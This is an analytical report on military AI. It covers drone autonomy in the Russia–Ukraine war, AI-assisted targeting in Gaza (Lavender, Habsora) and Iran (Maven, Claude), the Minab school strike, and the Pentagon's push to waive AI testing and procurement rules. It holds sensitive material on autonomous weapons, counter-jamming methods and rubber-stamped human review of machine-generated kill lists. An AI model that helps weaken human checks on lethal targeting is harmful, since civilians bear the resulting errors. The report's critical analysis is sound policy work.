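The Russian defence ministry has also taken more central control of drone warfare. In 2024 it created Rubicon, a centre that combines experienced drone crews with engineers and sends its units to important parts of the front. Private drone schools spread new techniques more widely. They can change what they teach as soon as the equipment changes, and engineers improve their products by watching students use them. A working drone has little value until thousands of soldiers can fly it. Ding makes much the same point about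 ordinary engineers and economic power.

Russia's long-range Geran drone began as the Iranian Shahed. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, Russia has kept redesigning it in combat. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 drones of this family against Ukraine and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

Russia has gone further than Ukraine towards weapons that choose their own targets. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to run AI but no parts that would let an operator control them. The drones have flown through heavy jamming, apparently selected targets on their own and coordinated with one another using visual markings. CSIS concludes that the V2U is likely fully autonomous and that Russia continues to develop it despite civilian casualties.

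CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian drones. More than half came from US-headquartered companies, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, and less than 9% came from Chinese companies. A company's home country doesn't show where Russia bought the chips, and some may well have reached Russia through Chinese traders. China matters more for the rest of the drone. It produces 90–98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and similar parts, according to Vision of Humanity. Ukraine also depends on Chinese parts, and a Chinese ban on selling it key drone components has encouraged its manufacturers to make more parts at home.

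The V2U runs on a commercial Nvidia computer, as does Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Quantum Systems supplies to Ukraine. Neither army needed a breakthrough in AI research. Russia adapts freely downloadable models such as Llama from the United States and Qwen from China, while Ukrainian engineers train small models on small image sets, often starting from open-source software. The war has sped up the use of existing AI, but on this evidence it has done little to improve what the best models can do.

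### People still fly most of the drones

In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely and that the drones were not really cooperating with each other. A first-person-view (FPV) drone strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. Ukraine wants autonomy largely because it is short of soldiers, so needing this many people is a failure by its own standard. In December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people still controlled the machines from a distance.

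Long-range attacks have also needed human skill. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful strikes on Russian oil refineries by early 2025. One operator said a typical mission plan ran to 15 to 20 pages and set out the flight minute by minute. The drone's computer could fly parts of the route, but a person mainly steered the final approach. Terminal guidance on an FPV drone reverses these roles, with a person flying the drone towards the target and AI steering the final approach.

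AI also performs worse in the conditions where soldiers most need it. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade camera images, crowded streets make the software less accurate, and both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns to make it misidentify targets. CSIS says AI can nevertheless detect decoys that fool people. But a model may recognise the decoys in its training images and fail on the next design, so Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their models.

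Fibre-optic cable is another way to counter jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them. Both armies use such drones. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it gives the pilot a clear picture until impact. Jamming created a need for drones that keep working without radio, and an army can meet some of that need without AI.

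Developers at the front describe their progress modestly. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says current systems have "task-level autonomy", meaning the software handles one job, such as tracking or terminal guidance. Some drones barely fit this description, such as Ukraine's Saker Scout, which Vision of Humanity reports can identify 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack by itself after losing its radio or GPS signal.

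Researchers also disagree somewhat about the V2U. CSIS's Russia study called it likely fully autonomous, but two months later CSIS wrote that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia had come closest. The disagreement may be about definitions. A drone that picks its own target within an area people assigned would count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even if people planned the mission. Either way, such weapons remain rare, though both sides use drones by the million.

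### A war for survival and a rivalry at peace

Ukraine had unusual motives. Its officers say they must replace soldiers with machines because Russia has far more people to lose. But Russia, which could end the war by withdrawing, also turned to garage workshops and fielded the more autonomous weapon, so a threat to national survival is probably not necessary for an army to adopt such weapons. Both armies have a constant supply of combat results, so they quickly learn what works and suffer losses if they keep buying what doesn't.

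Rivalry without large-scale combat had done much less. Ukraine had been fighting a smaller war with Russia since 2014, but Delta was still a fairly small project when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. Since then Ukraine has brought more than 200 of its own drone systems into service, most of them in 2024. Scharre thinks armed forces tend to be conservative about new ways of fighting partly because nobody really knows what will work until they try it in combat. His example is cavalry officers, who were not especially enthusiastic about tanks.

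Other countries are now trying to learn from Ukraine's experience. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Germany will adapt DELTA for its own forces but will not get access to Ukraine's combat data. Britain and Denmark have arranged to use Avengers Labs to train AI. In Britain, 92 defence companies applied and 12 got access. The United States is copying some of Ukraine's methods. These countries can obtain software and old battlefield images, but their soldiers will not be reporting daily on whether last week's update worked.

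The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers cut its connections so often that Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian soldiers suffered. Skydio says it had warned of the problem. Its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build a drone that could resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The X2 might have continued to look like a success if the United States had stayed at peace and sent no drones to Ukraine.

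## AI in target selection in Gaza and Iran

An air force rarely learns from combat that it has bombed the wrong house, so civilians depend on the people who check each target beforehand. In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and American militaries used software that produced targets much faster than people had by hand. Both militaries say that people still made the decisions.

### From raw data to an approved strike

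Specialists call such software a decision-support system because it gathers data and proposes targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video for objects such as vehicles and label each one with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by flight time, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

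Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer procedure that ends in that order. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders. The person who approves a strike therefore relies on information that someone else put in the database, perhaps years earlier.

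Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven programme, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could analyse about 33 times as many targets without spending less time on each, or analyse the same number and spend about 33 times as long on each. Commanders make that choice when they decide how many targets they want.

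### Habsora and Lavender

Israel's Habsora system, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings to bomb, and its Lavender system rates people. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous intelligence officers and a few public remarks by commanders.

The best-known figure comes from a public remark by Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, quoted in +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*. He said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. The military itself has also advertised Habsora's "fast pace".

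Kochavi's comparison overstates how powerful the software was. +972 Magazine also reports how many targets Israel attacked in each of its recent campaigns in Gaza, from which daily rates can be calculated.

| Campaign | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
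| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel was already attacking more than 100 targets a day in 2008, but it kept running out of them. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014, and none after ten days in 2021, even though the new targeting centre was working by then. In 2023 the army attacked three times as many targets a day and still had more. Better software may explain part of this, but the army had also broadened what it counted as a target. In the first five days, half of the 2,687 targets it bombed were "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings, which officers said it attacked largely to pressure civilians.

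*'Lavender'* (Yuval Abraham, 2024) describes the other system, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit gives examples of what might raise a score in such a system, including frequently changing phones or addresses and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

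According to the officers, analysts checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers use the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each junior militant, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that the system described is just a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

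The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham quotes. An Israeli colonel in charge of an AI centre described software that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, with a threshold for attack, though he stressed that people make the decisions. The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible.

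### Twenty seconds a target

At 20 seconds each, an officer can approve 100 targets in 33 minutes. Going through all 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

The older method was much slower. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran estimates that 20 officers might have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or one target for every 60 to 120 days of an officer's work. At that rate, Israel would have needed between about 26,000 and 51,000 officers to attack 429 targets a day, so it could not have kept up that pace with the old method.

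The army could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each target. At an hour per target, 429 targets a day would have kept 54 officers busy on eight-hour shifts, and the army's targeting centre had hundreds of staff. The pace of targeting explains why review could no longer take months, but not why it took only seconds. One of Abraham's sources, who defended the practice, said the reason was that a junior militant wasn't worth an officer's time.

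The short check was also badly suited to catching Lavender's errors. According to a senior officer, most of them happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Listening for a male voice would reveal that a militant's wife had his phone, but not that his son did.

If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The true number could be quite different. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a plausible range of about 7% to 13%. Changes in the threshold probably matter more than sampling error. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. At an error rate of 10%, the full list would have included 33,300 real militants, but +972 Magazine reports that Israel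 estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. The figures are still possible because the list also covered Islamic Jihad, but Lavender would have had to identify a very large share of both groups. The error rate was therefore probably above 10% when the list was longest.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project grew from labelling drone video into the system that Central Command now uses to plan strikes.

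By May 2025, the spending limit on the Pentagon's Maven contract with Palantir had passed $1 billion, and the software had more than 20,000 users. Palantir says the number of users doubles every six months, so CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later. That estimate relies on the vendor's claim and doesn't show how much those people use the software.

An American exercise series in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence of reliance. Using Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people could not do that work without the software, so the corps had come to depend on it. The smaller cell also had about a hundredth as many people to notice problems. Because no real civilians were at risk, the exercises did not test how well the cell would avoid harming them.

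NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and its procurement agency said the purchase took only six months after the requirement was stated. That is extremely fast for a defence ministry, let alone an alliance, but NATO was buying a finished product that the Americans had spent years developing. By November, *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) was calling Maven a flagship element of NATO's surveillance and reconnaissance programme.

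On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Maven took nine years to get this status, about as long as Ukraine's Delta took to become official. Soldiers were using both systems in war before they had official status.

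### What is known about its use in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command has confirmed that it used AI tools in the campaign. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools reduced work that had taken hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

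American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures that Vision of Humanity cites. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper makes a more modest comparison in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. CSIS and Cooper may have been measuring different things, but the number of targets an air force can hit also depends on its aircraft and missiles as well as its software.

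The role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is less clear. Claude had powered Maven's language features, and the armed forces reportedly kept using it in Iran despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, relays a *Washington Post* report that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The *New York Times* (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Defense One suggests that Claude mainly makes Maven's other parts easier to use, and notes that Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model.

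These reports are compatible if Maven's older components proposed the targets and Claude helped officers search and summarise the results. The United States' use of AI to select targets in Iran is well established, but nobody has shown publicly that a chatbot chose them. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

### The school in Minab

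On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the number of people killed, most of them children, range from about 150 to 182.

The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. According to Just Security, a fence was built to separate them between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the building as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly took the coordinates from those records without checking them against recent images.

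An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Palantir sells Maven largely on its ability to combine separate sources like these, so more software, properly connected, might have saved the school.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which relays CNN's reporting, cites three sources who describe a more deliberate failure. According to these sources, the Pentagon's targeting platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

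Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed out-of-date data that people had compiled. A later partisan newsletter article, Micah Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Those officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes, though the article's title names only AI.

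Software can contribute to such a disaster without making a mistake itself, by helping a force attack more targets. Suppose one record in a thousand wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A force that attacks 100 targets has about a one-in-ten chance of hitting such a building, while one that attacks 13,000 can expect to hit 13 unless it improves its checks.

Defense One argues that targeting in Iran moved faster than people could validate it. This may have been true later in the campaign, but it explains the first day less well, because the United States chose when to attack and the faulty record was years old. Twenty-five analysts could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one working week. Staffing cuts, which were also a decision, might explain why nobody did.

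### Who lowered the standard

One interpretation of these cases is that human review became a formality. A senior Israeli officer told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping approvals. He said officers had checked Lavender's output properly at first, then came to rely on it because it was usually right, which matches the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted for civilian AI. On this interpretation, using the software itself weakens human review, whatever the rules require.

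The other interpretation is that commanders had already chosen looser standards and the software helped them apply those standards faster. The order of events in Gaza supports this. On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Israeli military's spokesman said, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." The army had previously bombed only senior commanders in their family homes, but it now treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Officers told Abraham that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that in the first week they hardly considered civilian deaths. The blanket approval of Lavender's list came later. The army had used such software in 2021, but by the officers' account it only assisted analysts then, so having the software had not been enough to end the review.

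Rules could still restrain the army after it adopted the software. At one point commanders cut to five the number of civilian deaths they would accept for each junior militant. The same senior officer complained that this made attacks very difficult, because he could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Commanders then raised the limit.

Commanders probably did most of the loosening of targeting rules in Gaza, but they could not have carried out their policy without something like Lavender. Before the war, Israel did not know who most of the junior militants were. An order to kill all of them would have had little effect if identifying each one had taken weeks. The old procedure was slow enough to limit the bombing regardless of what the rules allowed, and Lavender removed that limit. It also made further loosening very easy. When the number of attacks fell, one officer acted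 on his own initiative and added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home.

Neither war was a contest between great powers. In Gaza, Israel was responding to a massacre by a much weaker enemy, and officers described superiors shouting at them for more targets rather than any fear that Hamas would get better software. These cases are strong evidence that armed forces at war will come to rely on AI for work that kills people, but they are much weaker evidence about whether rivalry with China would have the same effect in peacetime.

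The most useful evidence about the quality of review is secret in both Israel and the United States. It would include how often reviewers rejected a proposed target, how long they took, and how many errors they found at each threshold. If analysts rejected one target in five, their review had some effect, whereas a rejection rate near zero would suggest they approved targets automatically, since nobody believes the software was nearly perfect. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims about Israel's systems unless the IDF opens them to inspection. Sullivan's point about secrecy applies to the American case too. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target, according to Military Times. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April 2026, according to Egypt Independent,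 but the Pentagon had still not published them in September.

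## The Pentagon's attempt to remove its own procedural barriers

Ukraine and Israel loosened their rules on AI after enemies attacked them. The United States fears China but isn't fighting it, so the Pentagon's recent reforms are a better test of whether rivalry alone can overcome bureaucracy. The test is imperfect because American forces went to war with Iran in February 2026, but that war never threatened the survival of the United States.

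### The strategy of January 2026

In a memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) committed to becoming an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developers intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was asking officials to field models that might misbehave. But he did not define the word, and the preceding sentence is about how quickly the department learns and adopts. He may have meant only that one office should act before all the others agree.

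Hegseth wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He also created seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who reports progress every month. Users had to demonstrate the first results within six months, by 9 July.

Three of the projects concern fighting. Swarm Forge has elite units and technology companies try out new tactics, Agent Network develops AI agents that help plan campaigns and strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two others concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", while Project Grant aims, more vaguely, to make deterrence more dynamic. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are for office work.

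*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed the July deadline and by mid-August had made no statement about the projects' status. The silence alone would be weak evidence of failure, because Hegseth ordered the project leaders to show their work to the deputy secretary, not to the public. But Pentagon officials publicised GenAI.mil's user numbers all year and would probably have publicised a successful drone swarm too.

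Some of the reforms have to wait for the ordinary budget calendar. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a companion memo that requires managers of weapons portfolios to set money aside for rapid upgrades. The requirement starts with the budget for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

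Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, authority to operate, testing, contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh the risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and may waive "non-statutory requirements", rules the Pentagon made for itself. When a rule comes from Congress, the board can only refer the problem to more senior officials, who generally can't waive it either.

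The board could probably waive some of the Pentagon's own cybersecurity tests for the Army's hypothetical reconnaissance drone or speed up the approval of its software. It could not put the drone in the budget, stop a losing bidder from protesting to GAO, or waive the independent test report that the law requires before a major weapon enters full production.

Congress had also added new requirements in the defence act that became law three weeks before Hegseth signed his memo. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) lists several of them. The Pentagon had 180 days to write an AI security policy covering threats such as model tampering. It had until June to set up the team that would write its framework for assessing models.

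Hegseth also added a procedural barrier. He gave his AI office 90 days to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for buying AI. Suppliers already had to show that their models were secure, and would now have to show that the models were free of ideological "tuning".

Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, thinks the board will struggle to meet the 30-day target for new models. He found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authority to operate. Even after the Army has approved software for its office network, it often needs a separate assessment before it can use that software in the field. The board can help with a delay once somebody has reported it, but it doesn't create a standing procedure to prevent similar delays.

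The armed services also have no common standard for judging evidence that an AI system works. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start over and would not have to read the Air Force's results. The board could presumably waive the second evaluation, but a shared standard would let the Navy reuse the evidence, which would be faster and safer than doing without it.

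### The arguments for and against speed

Hegseth defended the strategy in a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters on 12 January. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the Pentagon would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying the department had never used AI to its full potential, although private companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars developing it.

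The complaint about bureaucracy is easy to believe. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, notes that the Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and established the current version in June 2025. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, doubts that an organisation that needs 12 years for this will quickly change how it fights. Officials, like officers, also risk more by approving a bad tool than by delaying a good one. Counting delay as a risk could make officials weigh both dangers.

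One legal objection is that Hegseth has turned safeguards from a minimum that every programme must meet into something a programme can negotiate away. The objection is more about staff capacity than about law, because whether a waiver is sensible or reckless may depend on whether an expert had time to study the case. That judgement takes experienced contracting officers and testers, whom the Pentagon has been losing to retirement, buyouts and layoffs. The strategy also gave contracting officers no method for judging a model's objectivity.

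An article in Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, argues that the strategy measures success by how fast the Pentagon adopts technology rather than how well it works. This criticism is only partly fair. Although Hegseth ordered monthly figures on deployment speed, he also told his AI office to measure usage and "mission impact" and to base future funding mainly on those results. But usage is much easier to count than impact, and a project leader who needs high usage to keep her budget has a reason to pursue it for its own sake.

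Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the Pentagon's internal barriers were long overdue for removal. But they think a 30-day deadline defeats its own purpose if it leaves no time for proper evaluation, because soldiers learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then stop using it. They make a similar complaint about NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, which makes the reliability of AI one of four priorities but provides no money for checking it and doesn't name an office to do so.

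CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, describes the same memorandum more favourably. Under President Biden, a civilian standards agency tested the most capable models, and companies took part voluntarily. Under NSPM-11, the government tests them in-house and makes reliability a term of the contract. In principle, a contract term is stronger than a voluntary test, but the Pentagon still needs people who can tell whether a supplier has met it.

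### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon has had its clearest success with GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth announced it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first model. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that staff could use it for sensitive but unclassified work such as writing documents and doing research.

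GenAI.mil had more than 800,000 users by 9 January, according to GovCIO Media. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) put the number at 1.5 million in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put it at almost 1.7 million by 2 July. The users came from a workforce of about 3 million, including civilians and contractors.

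These figures count people who have used the site, perhaps only once. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, calls the June figure "daily users", probably by mistake. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI almost every day for their jobs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

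Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a much higher figure from another senior official. The site cannot have had 2 million users in a week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it. Mazol's total nearly matched the one from early July, so it may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

By Mazol's figures, about 57% of the workforce had tried GenAI.mil and about 17% used it nearly every day. The near-daily use is better evidence of diffusion, if it matters to those users' work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the intended uses of the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, which include policy and logistics documents and routine tasks such as filling out travel forms. Hale reports that officials have used GenAI.mil to write reports to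 Congress. A chatbot can make these reports quicker to write, including those required by law, which the Barrier Removal Board can't waive.

By April, staff had also built 100,000 AI agents to carry out tasks for them, but that figure doesn't show how many of the agents people still use. Two combat formations provide somewhat better evidence. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Pentagon team is helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps change how they work. Diffusion usually requires such changes, though the two formations are a small part of the armed forces and the 18th Airborne Corps was already an unusually keen user of Maven.

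Generative AI seems to have become part of ordinary office work for perhaps a sixth of the Pentagon's workforce. Most of the rest have access to GenAI.mil, but it is not yet part of their routine work. Neither group's experience shows that a brigade would fight worse without it.

The Pentagon also started late, opening GenAI.mil three years after ChatGPT became available to civilians in late 2022. Mazol said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, mostly through models that military laboratories had built. Judging by Stanford's figures, generative AI took almost three years to reach 53% of the population, while GenAI.mil reached a similar share of the Pentagon in about seven months. But many of its users had presumably already tried a chatbot at home, and their employer was urging them to use GenAI.mil.

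The January strategy can account for only part of GenAI.mil's adoption. The site already had 800,000 users on the day Hegseth signed the strategy, almost half of the total that Mazol gave in September. The Pentagon had signed contracts with the AI companies six months earlier and launched the site before the board existed.

### The wait for ChatGPT

When GenAI.mil opened, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon join Gemini. In his January speech, Hegseth promised Grok by the end of the month. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both arrived on 31 August, Grok about seven months late and ChatGPT about eight weeks late. Claude never arrived, because the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use.

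Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT's approval followed "months of security testing". Both new models had to meet the Pentagon's security standard for sensitive unclassified data. The delay fits Courtney's estimate of three to six months or more, and it affected a project that the defence secretary had personally promoted. It doesn't strictly breach the 30-day rule, which concerns new models from suppliers, and a company's next model may get through faster once its service has approval.

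Progress on classified networks was mixed. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to run advanced models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the department did not add evaluators or lawyers to match. Yet in late September Mazol still described the spread of these models across secret and top-secret networks as something the department would do in the future.

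Waivers cannot fix the shortage of computing power that worries Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He told a conference in September that adding AI to everything "scares" him because neither the Pentagon nor industry has enough. He wants staff to use smaller models where these are good enough. The department would then sometimes deliberately choose an older or weaker model, which would be sensible but would not quite fit Hegseth's aim of having the "latest and greatest".

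### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to offset China's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of drones and other autonomous systems within two years. Led by Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, it was an attempt to use the rivalry with China to overcome slow procurement.

Money was an early problem for Replicator. *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024) reported the planned cost on 11 March 2024. Ten days later, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (Albon, 2024) reported that Congress had provided far less than Hicks had predicted, although more money might come by another route. *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (Albon, 2024) reported that the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software projects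 by that August.

When the two years ended, Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems rather than thousands, a clear failure by its own standard. But delivering hundreds of drones in two years was still quick compared with the 11 years that a major weapons programme takes on average.

In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend against small drones. *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024) reports that the Pentagon would request the money in its budget for fiscal year 2026, which began more than a year after the announcement. Pentagon officials can set a new priority quickly, but they can't make Congress vote on the funding any sooner.

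The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group later took over Replicator's work. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys cheap small drones after competitive trials called Gauntlets. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the best companies in the second trial. Choosing products through trials resembles Ukraine's method, but 60,000 drones is only about two days of Ukrainian production if President Zelensky's figure of 10 million a year is right.

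The Pentagon's biggest announced delivery consisted mostly of defences against drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reproduces a November press release about equipment worth roughly $782 million that went to Central Command during the year. Of the more than 25,000 items, over 24,000 were defences against drones, about 1,300 were attack drones, and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. An attack drone doesn't need AI if it only flies to fixed coordinates.

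Replicator might have counted as a partial success if those roughly 1,400 attack drones and vessels had arrived in 2025. But they went to the command that was fighting Iran, so they are better evidence of what the Pentagon does in a war than of what fear of China makes it do in peacetime. The large share of defensive equipment supports the same conclusion, since commanders in the Middle East needed protection from drones that were already attacking them.

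Hegseth wants to buy on a much larger scale. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October he asked for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. He wanted the money to come through the same separate budget bill, which Congress is unlikely to pass at its full size. Congress may find some of the money elsewhere, but it has not yet agreed to pay for the Pentagon's plan, despite the rivalry with China.

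### Cuts to the testing office

Hegseth removed one barrier quickly and on his own authority. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a series of embarrassing weapons failures, to judge independently whether new weapons work. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions". A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites GAO's finding that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and says its budget fell by almost 80%.

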